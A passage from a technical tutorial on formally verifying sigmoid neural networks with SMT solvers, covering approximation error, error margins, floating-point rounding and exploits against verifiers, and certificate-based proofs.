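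dReal appears to have changed little in recent years. The package listing *SMT Solver for Nonlinear Theories of Reals* still offered version 4.21.6.2 in March 2026, with installation instructions for Ubuntu 18.04 and 20.04 and for macOS up to version 11.

Yices2 has changed the most since the motor study. In *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026) added the exponential and sine functions to it. Their method replaces these functions with approximations but keeps the polynomial arithmetic, and builds a solution step by step. A separate component checks the partial solution against the actual functions and refines the formula if necessary. In their tests, the prototype outperformed the leading solvers on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems. The method could suit sigmoid networks well, because a solver for polynomial arithmetic can handle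 the product of h and e^(−z) exactly and approximate only the exponential.

Z3 has no comparable support. Zucker's *CEGARing Exponentials into Z3 with Intervals and Python Coroutines* works around this with a loop that passes candidate solutions between Z3 and an interval arithmetic library. Z3 accepts a file that declares `exp` by hand with `declare-fun`, but it treats the symbol as an uninterpreted function. The formula exp(1) < 2 is a quick check for any solver. It should be unsat because e is about 2.718, but it is sat if `exp` is uninterpreted.

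### When to leave the approximation to the solver

For a small network, a solver with built-in support for the exponential function is easier to use because the user doesn't have to choose cells or round constants by hand, two common sources of false proofs. Such a solver is also useful for testing a hand-made encoding. If a linear solver returns unsat for a property and dReal returns delta-sat, running the network on dReal's solution may expose a wrong constant.

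The bigger advantage is that the property itself can be nonlinear. In the train example, the exact rule is that the network must advise braking whenever

v² > 1.4 · (distance to the other train − 400),

with the speed v in metres per second and the distance in metres. Linear arithmetic cannot express v² for a variable speed. iSAT and dReal accept the rule as it stands, although Grundt and colleagues tested only fixed ranges of speed and position.

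For controllers that act repeatedly on a physical system, Ivanov and colleagues use the fact that the sigmoid solves a differential equation. If h starts at 1/2 and changes at the rate z · h · (1 − h), it reaches σ(z) after one unit of time. The network then becomes part of a larger system of differential equations, so tools for such systems can analyse it together with the physical system it controls. In their comparison, a piecewise-linear encoding solved by an optimization program was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the running time of their method grew linearly.

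Encoding the sigmoid by hand is better when the property is linear and the network is too large for these solvers, or when several neurons' errors nearly cancel. Sloping lines preserve part of the connection between neurons, which interval rules lose by treating each variable separately. A user can also give iSAT or dReal a file that includes true conditions linking neurons, such as the symmetry axiom.

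## Working out what the approximation error does to the verdict

A solver's answer is about the formula in the file, and what it proves about the real network depends on how the formula treats the sigmoid. Besides enclosures, substitutes and delta-weakened formulas, there are *under-approximations*. These are the opposite of enclosures: they allow only true input-output pairs of the sigmoid, but not all of them. If the formula contains the negated property, the answers mean:

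| treatment of σ | unsat | sat |
|---|---|---|
| enclosure | the property holds | inconclusive |
| under-approximation | inconclusive | the property is false |
| substitute | the property holds for the substitute network only | the property is false for the substitute network only |
| delta-weakened formula | the property holds | the network violates the property or comes close to doing so |

An enclosure allows every run of the real network, so unsat is a proof, but a sat answer may be spurious.

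With an under-approximation, every solution is a run of the real network, so sat means that the network violates the property. Unsat rules out violations only among the runs that the formula allows. Linear arithmetic has no useful under-approximation of the sigmoid, because it can pick out only isolated points on the curve, and with rational coefficients, only the point (0, 1/2). The practical alternative is to run the real network on individual inputs, as tests and attacks do.

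A substitute adds some false pairs and leaves out some true ones, so neither argument applies. One substituted neuron is enough to invalidate an unsat answer, even if the formula encloses all the others.

A delta-weakened formula, like an enclosure, allows every run of the real network, so an unsat result is a proof about that network. In the running example, delta-sat means that the real output is either above the limit or at most 4.5δ below it. Isac and colleagues describe a similar weakening, in which the output has to reach only −ε instead of 0.

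### A false proof of property C

Suppose a file replaces the sigmoid with straight lines between its values at the integers. The running example needs only four lines, because the chords from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 have the same slope:

```
(define-fun s ((z Real)) Real
  (ite (<= z (- 2.0)) (+ 0.262757 (* 0.071777 z))
  (ite (<= z (- 1.0)) (+ 0.418679 (* 0.149738 z))
  (ite (<= z 1.0)     (+ 0.5      (* 0.231059 z))
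                      (+ 0.581321 (* 0.149738 z))))))
(assert (= h1 (s z1)))
(assert (= h2 (s z2)))
```

For property C (y ≤ 0.24), the solver returns unsat. When x is between 0 and 0.5, both pre-activations lie between −1 and 1, where the substitute for the sigmoid is a single line with slope 0.231059. The pre-activations differ by 1, so the output is about 0.2311 throughout this range, and it is lower everywhere else. The substitute network therefore satisfies property C, but the real network violates it, with an output of 0.2449 at x = 0.25.

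Comparing the two networks at a few inputs may not reveal the problem. At x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, both pre-activations are integers, so the networks agree except for the rounding of the constants. At x = 0.25, the substitute makes h1 too low and h2 too high by 0.0069 each, and both errors lower y. They occur because the chords run below the curve to the right of 0 and above it to the left.

### Repairing the proof with an error margin

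A substitute can still prove properties of the real network if its distance from the sigmoid has a known limit ε. Suppose the activations of one layer are wrong by at most d. The error in the next layer then has a limit too:

1. For each neuron in the next layer, add up the absolute values of its incoming weights, and let R be the largest of these sums. An error of at most d in every activation shifts a pre-activation by at most R · d. The bias is the same in both networks, so it adds no error.
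2. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so this shift changes the sigmoid's value by at most R · d/4.
3. The substitute differs from the sigmoid at the shifted pre-activation by at most ε.

Adding the last two amounts gives

new error ≤ ε + (R/4) · d.

R is the layer's largest absolute row sum, since each row of the weight matrix holds one neuron's incoming weights. The network's inputs have no error, so the error after the first hidden layer is at most ε. For an output layer without an activation function, only step 1 applies, and the error is at most R · d. The limit ε must hold at every pre-activation the substitute network can reach, some of which may lie slightly outside the real network's range.

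In the running example, the formula for chord errors gives ε ≈ 0.0120 for chords of width 1. The output weights are 1 and −1, so R is 2 and the output error is at most 0.0241. To prove an upper limit for the real network, the file must test a limit that is lower by this margin:

| property | limit to test | largest output of the substitute network | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: y ≤ 0.3 | 0.2759 | 0.2311 | proved |
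| C: y ≤ 0.24 | 0.2159 | 0.2311 | not proved |

Failing the stricter test does not refute property C. To refute it, we must add the margin to the limit. If the substitute's output exceeded 0.2641 anywhere, the real output there would exceed 0.24. The substitute's maximum is 0.2311, which lies between the two test limits, so this substitute can't show whether property C holds.

Chords of width 1/4 are narrow enough to settle the verdict. They reduce the margin to a sixteenth of its previous size, which is less than 0.0016. The substitute network then reaches 0.2449, because the chords meet the sigmoid curve at 0.5 and −0.5. This is above 0.2416, so the solver's sat answer proves that the real network violates property C.

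### How the margin grows with depth

If every layer after the first has the same R, the error after k hidden layers is at most

ε · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(k−1)), with q = R/4.

For chords of width 1, the limits on the error of each activation are:

| R | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.120 |
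| 8 | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.084 | 0.373 | over 1 |
| 40 | 0.012 | 0.132 | over 1 | over 1 | over 1 |

Below R = 4, the error levels off as the network gets deeper. At R = 4 it grows steadily, and above that exponentially. An error limit of 1 or more is useless, because the sigmoid's values already lie between 0 and 1.

Wide layers can easily have large row sums. For example, a neuron with 392 incoming weights of average size 0.1 has a row sum of about 39. Finer chords reduce the error, but deep networks need many of them. For R = 40 and five layers, keeping the error below 0.01 takes about 116 chords per unit of z.

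The step envelopes of Li and colleagues lead to a similar calculation. Their bound on the output error is the step width times a constant C, which contains the products of the activation slopes and row sums. For L sigmoid layers with equal row sums, including the output layer, it becomes

C = (1 + q + … + q^(L−1)) / 2.

A step width below m/(2C) provably always gives a definite answer, where m is the size of the correct class's smallest lead over a rival. If m is 0.1 and the network has three layers, the width must be below 0.0143 for R = 8 and below 0.0009 for R = 40. A width below 0.0009 means more than 1,100 steps per unit of z. Wider steps may also work, since the formula is based on the worst case in every layer.

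### Why bounds inside the formula usually do better

With chords of width 1, the margin method proves y ≤ 0.2552. An enclosure with cells of the same width proves y ≤ 0.2452, which is much closer to the true maximum of 0.2449.

The margin is larger because it allows for an error of 0.0120 in both neurons at every input. The chords' error comes close to 0.0120 only where z is between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. At the inputs with the highest outputs, both pre-activations lie between −1 and 1, where the error is at most 0.0071. Calculating ε separately for each part of the curve would remove most of the difference here, but the enclosure does this automatically.

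In deeper networks, the assumed slope of 1/4 often matters more. Suppose the running example had another sigmoid neuron,

g = σ(20·h1 − 20·h2),

and the property were g ≤ 0.995. This is true, because the pre-activation is at most about 4.9 and the sigmoid there is about 0.9926. The new neuron has a row sum of 40, so the margin is 11ε, or about 0.132. To prove the property, the substitute would have to stay below 0.863, but it reaches about 0.989.

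The enclosure limits h1 − h2 to 0.2452, which keeps the new pre-activation below 4.91. The upper line for the cell from 4 to 5 then keeps g below 0.994, so the proof succeeds. At these pre-activations, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.007, so errors in the first layer hardly affect g.

A file can also replace the sigmoids with functions that err only in the safe direction. To prove an upper limit on y = h1 − h2, it can replace the first sigmoid with a function that never lies below the curve, and the second with one that never lies above it. The real output then cannot exceed the calculated one. In deeper networks, the same activation can raise the output through one connection and lower it through another, so a bound on one side may not be enough. Interval arithmetic handles this by keeping both a lower and an upper bound for every neuron.

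An ordinary substitute with a margin still has practical advantages. It gives one activation for each pre-activation, so the input determines all the other values in the formula, and solvers built for piecewise linear networks, such as Marabou, can handle it directly. This makes it a reasonable choice for shallow networks with small row sums when the property holds by a wide margin.

### What to do with a sat answer

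A sat answer from an enclosure or a substitute gives an input to try on the real network:

1. Take only the input from the solution and discard the solver's values for neurons and outputs.
2. Check that the input lies in the permitted region.
3. Calculate lower and upper bounds on the real network's outputs for this input.
4. If the bounds show that the property fails, report the violation with the input.
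5. If they show that the property holds at this input, refine the approximation and run the solver again.
6. If they are too wide to decide, calculate them more precisely. Report "unknown" if time runs out before either a violation or a proof.

For property C, a solver using an enclosure with cells of width 1 might return x = 0.05. The enclosure allows outputs up to 0.2452 there, but the real output is about 0.2359, so the counterexample is false. The solver could also return x = 0.2, where the real output is about 0.2443 and the violation is genuine. After a false counterexample, a short search from the same input is worth trying before refining the enclosure. Increasing x from 0.05 reaches real violations at about 0.103.

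Discarding the solver's neuron values matters because a solution can contain wrong activations and still give an input that violates the property. At x = 0.2, the enclosure allows values of h1 and h2 slightly off the sigmoid curve. Wu and colleagues' refinement algorithm reports a genuine counterexample only if every neuron's value matches the sigmoid. Taken literally, it would reject this solution and refine the formula, although the input already disproves the property.

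A genuine violation may also come from how the property describes the inputs. Wu and colleagues use a second network to generate changes such as fog, so the fault may lie in the generated image rather than in the classifier. They recommend examining the counterexample to see which network failed. If the generator is at fault, more training data of that kind may improve it.

The check should not simply relax the property, because doing so can make a true property appear false. Ladner and colleagues explain that editions of the verification competition before 2026 accepted counterexamples within a fixed tolerance, to allow for rounding. In the running example, y ≤ 0.245 is true, but a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept x = 0.25 as a counterexample, because the output there is about 0.24492. One tool could then prove the property while another "refuted" it, and both answers would count as correct.

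Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers recalculate the output with a fixed version of the software. A counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that answered unsat. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right.

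### Why "no counterexample found" is not a proof

A timeout, a failed attack or a false counterexample leaves other inputs unexamined. How much this matters depends on how rare the violations are. Random tests would probably find a violation of property C, since about 15% of the inputs violate it. Twenty random tests would all miss only about 4% of the time. But if a network had 20 input variables and violated its property only when each of them lay in such a band, a random test would find a violation with probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

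Attacks search more cleverly, but they can miss violations too. *SoundnessBench* contains 26 networks with 206 known counterexamples that standard attacks do not find. It trains each network to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying all other nearby inputs correctly. It aims for small errors, because larger ones would be easier for attacks to detect. It then removes every problem whose planted counterexample either turned out not to be a real one or could be found by a stronger attack. It also includes ordinary problems, so that a tool cannot pass by assuming that every problem has a hidden counterexample.

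The benchmark was a response to a difficulty in the 2023 competition. Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set on vision transformers, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of the way it used an external solver. The lack of counterexamples had made the mistake hard to notice.

### Published substitutes without an error bound

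In *Logical Approximation and Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Lobo, Finger and Preto replace a whole network with a piecewise linear function. Their test network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and learned the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They sampled its output at 250 random points and fitted three planes to the results by least squares, then added four triangular pieces to join the planes. An SMT-based solver checked the properties of the fitted function.

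It found that if the output is at least 0.75, changing each input by up to 0.25 keeps the output at or above 0.5. With changes of up to 0.3, the output could fall below 0.5. Both results apply only to the fitted function, because a least-squares fit does not limit the error between the sampled points.

If the error were known to be at most η, proving the property for the real network would require shifting both thresholds. The solver would need to show that whenever the fitted output is at least 0.75 − η, it stays at or above 0.5 + η after the change. Shifting only the 0.5 threshold would leave out inputs for which the real output is at least 0.75 but the fitted output is slightly lower.

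Lobo and colleagues also checked that the output can take the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. For the real network, two test runs could establish this without a solver. If the network is continuous, and one input gives an output of at most 0.1 and another gives at least 0.9, the output must take every value in between.

Kokke, Komendantskaya and Kienitz released *StarChild* in 2020 as a library for checking neural networks in F\*, a programming language that passes proofs to an SMT solver. The numbers in its introductory example show the effect of replacing the sigmoid with a linear approximation. The example is a single sigmoid neuron that computes the logical AND of two inputs, with both weights equal to 228300/13 and a bias of −337910/13. The example asserts that the output is exactly 1 if both inputs are within 0.24 of 1, and exactly 0 if one input is within 0.24 of 0 and the other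 is within 0.24 of either 0 or 1.

A true sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so these assertions are false for the real neuron. The difference can also be large. For the inputs 0.24 and 1.24, the pre-activation is −2, and the sigmoid gives 0.119 instead of 0. For the check to succeed, the encoding must use a function that is already 0 at −2, such as the line 1/2 + z/4 clipped to [0, 1].

The neuron does satisfy a weaker property. Over the input ranges in the example, rounding its output to the nearest whole number always gives the correct result, because the output is above 0.99 if both inputs are near 1 and below 0.12 otherwise. An assertion that compared the output with 1/2 would express this property without approximating the sigmoid, since a fixed threshold on the output of a final sigmoid can be replaced by one on its input.

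The same group also suggested deploying the substitute network itself, which removes the need for an error bound. Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020), in *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, point out that many different networks can perform the same task about equally well, so developers may "verify and deploy a different neural network instead", for example one with piecewise linear activations. If the deployed program uses the integer chords from the false proof, property C is true for it, since its output never exceeds about 0.2311. The developers would still have to test the new network's accuracy and retrain it if its predictions had got worse.

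## Checking that the result holds for the program that runs

All the proofs so far are about real numbers. A deployed network computes with numbers of limited precision, so its outputs differ slightly from those in the formula, even if the developers deploy the same piecewise linear substitute that they verified.

### Where the program departs from the formula

Floating-point arithmetic rounds the result of each operation to a number that the computer can store. The order of additions therefore matters. With 64-bit numbers,

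```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

The difference is usually this small, but it can be as large as the result itself. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi et al., 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. Adding from left to right gives 0, because 64-bit floating-point numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart and rounding removes the 2020. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 2020.

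Programmers rarely choose the order of these additions. The library that computes a sum of 784 products may split it between processor cores, and may split it differently on another machine.

The sigmoid adds another source of error, because the program computes e^(−z) with a library routine that is only approximate. Rounding can even break the sigmoid's basic properties. For example, a solver can use the range axiom to prove that the output is below 1, which is true of the exact sigmoid. But with 32-bit numbers, e^(−17) is too small to change the 1 that the program adds it to, so at z = 17 the program returns exactly 1 and violates the property the solver proved.

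### Verified images that the program misclassifies

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for such violations in image classifiers using MIPVerify, a verifier for ReLU networks that passes the problem to an optimization program. MIPVerify is complete in theory, meaning it should find a misclassified image within the permitted changes if one exists.

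Their search looks for images on the very edge of what the verifier accepts:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just reports that no permitted change alters the classification.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Add random noise of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, stay within the permitted changes, and run the real program until rounding tips it over.

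They took 32 handwritten digits from MNIST and 32 colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and ran each network with five ways of computing its convolutional layers, all available in the PyTorch library. In 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that the program misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled it out:

| implementation | digits, of 32 | photographs, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
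| processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method saves time by rearranging the calculation, but this makes rounding errors larger. The counts are a poor guide to how often ordinary images cause failures, because the search is designed to pick borderline ones. MIPVerify also rounds its calculations, so some of the 82 failures may be due to the verifier rather than the program.

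Looser verifiers have some protection by accident. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose for such close cases. An enclosure of the sigmoid leaves similar slack. But this slack is no guarantee when its size is unknown, and Jia and Rinard also built a network that CROWN wrongly declared robust for all five implementations.

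### Putting a limit on the program's rounding

To compare the slack with the rounding error in the running example, suppose the program uses 32-bit numbers and its exponential routine has a relative error of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷.

- Doubling x is exact. Subtracting 1 causes an error of at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in z2, which the sigmoid reduces to a quarter or less.
- The error in the exponential changes each activation by at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, again because σ(1 − σ) is at most 1/4.
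- The addition and division inside each sigmoid, and the final subtraction, each add less than 0.6 × 10⁻⁷.

Together these errors change y by less than one millionth. The two-line enclosure proved y ≤ 0.26 in real arithmetic, so the program's output stays below 0.260001 and property B (y ≤ 0.3) holds for the program too.

Long sums need a larger allowance for rounding error. A 32-bit sum of n products, added in any order, is off by at most about n · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 784 pixels between 0 and 1 and weights of average size 0.1, this limit is about 0.004, which changes the sigmoid's output by less than 0.001. The actual error is usually far smaller. The layer-by-layer calculation that tracks a substitute's error margin can include these limits too.

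The formula for long sums assumes that the program multiplies and adds the terms directly, which the Winograd method does not do. Jia and Rinard point out that such methods, or a shorter number format, either invalidate a guarantee of this kind or require a new analysis. They also reject the popular practice of verifying a slightly larger input range, such as 0.1 instead of 0.09999, in the hope of covering the rounding error. Without a calculated limit on that error, nobody knows whether the larger range covers it.

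### When the verifier rounds

A verifier that uses floating-point numbers can also get its own proof wrong. Zombori and colleagues exploited this in MIPVerify with a ReLU neuron whose largest value is

ω − ω + 1, with ω = 10¹⁷.

The program that runs the network adds the bias of 1 last and gets 1. The verifier's optimization program adds the 1 to one of the huge numbers first and loses it to rounding, so the verifier treats the neuron as permanently 0. Three different optimization programs all missed the neuron's true behaviour in every one of the 8,500 combinations of ω and another weight that were tested.

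They then used this neuron as a switch in an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the modified network adds one to the digit it would have output. Since this pixel is 0 in every MNIST image and the permitted change was 0.1, an attacker can trigger the switch on any image. The true error rate under attack was therefore 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

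Weights of 10¹⁷ look suspicious, but Zombori and colleagues could spread the factor over extra layers. With 50 layers, weights of about 2 are enough for the product to exceed 2⁵³, where a 64-bit floating-point sum starts to lose the 1.

Their defence is to change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size, so that the two huge terms no longer cancel. In about half of the cases this permanently disables the switch, and in the other half it makes the neuron's value so large that the verifier is very likely to detect it. In one test of the second kind, MIPVerify detected the problem on 98.3% of the images, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The defence is easy to apply, but it works only against this one trick, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others exist.

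The same sum can also lead a verifier that makes no errors to approve an unsafe program. In exact arithmetic, ω + 1 − ω is 1, so if a network is safe whenever this neuron equals 1, the verifier correctly proves it safe. A machine that adds from left to right gets 0, so the deployed program can be unsafe even though the proof is correct for the real-valued network.

Exact fractions therefore prevent rounding errors only in the verifier, and they are slow. Jia and Rinard add that any bounds calculated before the solver starts must also be exact. Outward rounding, which iSAT uses, is faster and also keeps the verifier's own proof sound.

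### Proofs that another program can check

A third option is to allow the solver to round but require it to output a proof that a small separate program can check exactly. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes such proofs for networks with ReLU activations.

The certificates rest on Farkas' lemma, which says that if a list of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply some of them by positive numbers and add the results to get a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers are the certificate. However the solver found them, the checker only has to confirm that none is negative, that all the variables cancel, and that the number left on the right is negative.

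The two-line proof of property B has this certificate:

| inequality | multiplier |
|---|---|
| h1 − 0.204·z1 ≤ 0.528 | 1 |
| −h2 + 0.204·z2 ≤ −0.472 | 1 |
| z1 − 2x ≤ 0 | 0.204 |
| 2x − z2 ≤ 1 | 0.204 |
| y − h1 + h2 ≤ 0 | 1 |
| −y ≤ −0.3 | 1 |

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −0.04, so the conditions contradict each other, which anyone can check by hand.

Gokavarapu proves that a system with d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. Property B has six variables, so seven multipliers would be enough. A ReLU network usually needs many certificates, because each combination of active and inactive neurons that the solver rules out has its own system of inequalities. The same is true of a sigmoid divided into cells.

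The example shows that Farkas certificates also work for sigmoid networks, once straight lines enclose the curve. The certificate doesn't prove that the lines enclose it, so a complete proof must also check this. The four-point check from *Certified but Private* can do so, using fractions as lower and upper bounds on the sigmoid's values. Neither the certificate nor this check covers mistakes in translating the network or rounding in the deployed program.

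### Translating the program's own arithmetic

We can write the program's arithmetic into the formula instead of bounding the difference between the program and the formula. SMT-LIB has a theory of floating-point numbers in which addition rounds as it does on a processor. The formula must then fix the order of additions in every sum, so the proof covers only programs that add in that order. The theory has no exponential function, so the formula must also either describe, step by step, the library routine that computes it or give lower and upper bounds on the routine's results. Jia and Rinard note that deployed SMT-based verifiers for neural networks do not model floating-point arithmetic exactly, for speed.

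Fixed-point numbers are simpler. They are whole numbers with an agreed scale, such as 59 standing for 59/256. Adding them causes no rounding, so the order of addition does not matter unless the sum overflows. SMT solvers can represent them as *bit-vectors*, which are fixed-length strings of 0s and 1s with the usual computer operations.

Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get the same advantage on floating-point hardware. Suppose every activation and weight is a multiple of 1/16. Each product is then a multiple of 1/256, and so is the exact sum. If the program's sum is off by less than 1/512, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives the exact sum on any machine.

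With a limited number of possible pre-activations, the program can also look up the sigmoid in a table instead of calculating it. The formula can contain the same table, which makes the translation exact. Take a version of the running example that accepts only the inputs −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and stores activations as multiples of 1/256. Its pre-activations are whole numbers from −3 to 2, so six entries are enough:

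```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const k (_ BitVec 16))    ; k = 2x
(assert (bvsle #xfffe k))          ; -2 <= k
(assert (bvsle k #x0002))          ; k <= 2
(define-fun T ((z (_ BitVec 16))) (_ BitVec 16)
  (ite (= z #xfffd) #x000c         ; z = -3:  12
  (ite (= z #xfffe) #x001f         ; z = -2:  31
  (ite (= z #xffff) #x0045         ; z = -1:  69
  (ite (= z #x0000) #x0080         ; z =  0: 128
  (ite (= z #x0001) #x00bb         ; z =  1: 187
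                    #x00e1))))))   ; z =  2: 225
; negated property C: the output is at least 62/256
(assert (bvsge (bvsub (T k) (T (bvsub k #x0001))) #x003e))
(check-sat)
```

The limit of 0.24 in property C is 61.44/256, so a violation requires an integer output of at least 62. The largest output is 128 − 69 = 59, so the solver returns unsat.

Property C is true for this program but false for the original network, which reaches 0.2449 at x = 0.25, an input the small program never receives. A proof for a quantized network, one that stores its numbers with fewer bits, therefore does not by itself prove the same property for the original network. Extending the proof to the original would require an error margin, as with any other substitute network.

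Tables also remove the ties that numerical bounds cannot resolve. In the mirrored network y = σ(x) + σ(−x), the table entries for z and −z add to exactly 256 (31 + 225, for example), so a solver can prove y ≤ 1 by checking finitely many cases.

The file must also handle overflow as the program does. Bit-vector arithmetic wraps around, so 100 + 100 gives −56 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. Many quantized networks instead stop at the largest value, 127. In the file above, 16 bits can hold every result.

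### ESBMC and quantized graph networks

Writing such formulas by hand is impractical for a real program. ESBMC reads C code and turns it into an SMT formula with the same arithmetic. In 2021, Sena and colleagues proposed using this kind of model checking for quantized neural networks. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) applies it to graph neural networks, which take a set of connected points as input and pass numbers along the connections. In the networks it studies, every point also receives a total over the whole graph.

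Their theory covers the sigmoid. Each number has only finitely many possible values, so the decision procedure can look up the activation function value by value, as in a table. Verification is therefore decidable without assuming Schanuel's conjecture. But Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove that it is complete for a class known to be harder than NP if the graph can be of any size. With a limit on the number of points, checking whether a suitable graph exists is NP-complete.

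The prototype, which translates a trained PyTorch network into C and passes it to ESBMC, handles less than the theory. It supports ReLU and similar functions, but the sigmoid is listed as needing an approximation. A small lookup table would not remove that need for the networks in the experiments, because PyTorch's method stored only the weights in 8 bits and kept the activations in floating point.

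For a tiny test network with three layers of three values each, the times were:

| points in the graph | possible graphs | time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.09 seconds |
| 2 | 16 | 0.10 seconds |
| 3 | 512 | 0.85 seconds |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2.6 seconds |
| 5 | about 34 million | 10 seconds |
| 6 | about 69 billion | 33 seconds |

A trained ReLU network was much harder. With one layer and only two hidden values per point, ESBMC took 17 seconds for one point and an hour and a half for two. These times do not apply directly to feed-forward networks, which have no unknown connections, but they show that the time needed to check a bit-for-bit translation of trained weights can grow quickly.

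The order of additions is also a problem here. The proof replaces k + k + … + k with (1 + 1 + … + 1) · k. Chernobrovkin and colleagues found that this equality holds in some fixed-point formats but not in floating point. They also assume that the network adds neighbours' values in one particular order, but acknowledge that real implementations may not.

In their tests on a dataset of protein interactions, storing the weights in 8 bits made the models 74% smaller and nearly always changed the accuracy by less than 0.1%. But accuracy is an average over test inputs, so similar accuracy doesn't show that a property verified for one version of a network holds for the other, even on the worst input.

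### What a verification report should state

Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state what they require of the program that runs the network. A reader also needs the details of the translation to repeat the proof. For property B, the report could look like this:

| item | entry |
|---|---|
| weights | the exact stored values, with a checksum of the file |
| property | y ≤ 0.3 for every x from −1 to 1 |
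| treatment of the sigmoid | one upper line for h1, valid for z1 from −2 to 2, and one lower line for h2, valid for z2 from −3 to 1 |
| result in real arithmetic | y ≤ 0.26 |
| arithmetic of the program | 32-bit floating point, with a relative error of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the exponential |
| limit on the rounding error | 0.000001 |
| solver | name, version, options and answer (unsat) |
| arithmetic of the solver | exact fractions |
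| evidence | the six multipliers and the check of both lines |

The solver's version matters because later tests can expose bugs, as they did for the 2023 version of Marabou. If the solver returned delta-sat or a candidate solution, the report should also give the chosen precision and the real network's output at the reported input.

Some changes after verification invalidate only part of the report. A new graphics card or math library affects the rounding limit but leaves the real-number proof intact. Retraining the network or storing its weights in 8 bits changes the weights, so the solver has to run again.
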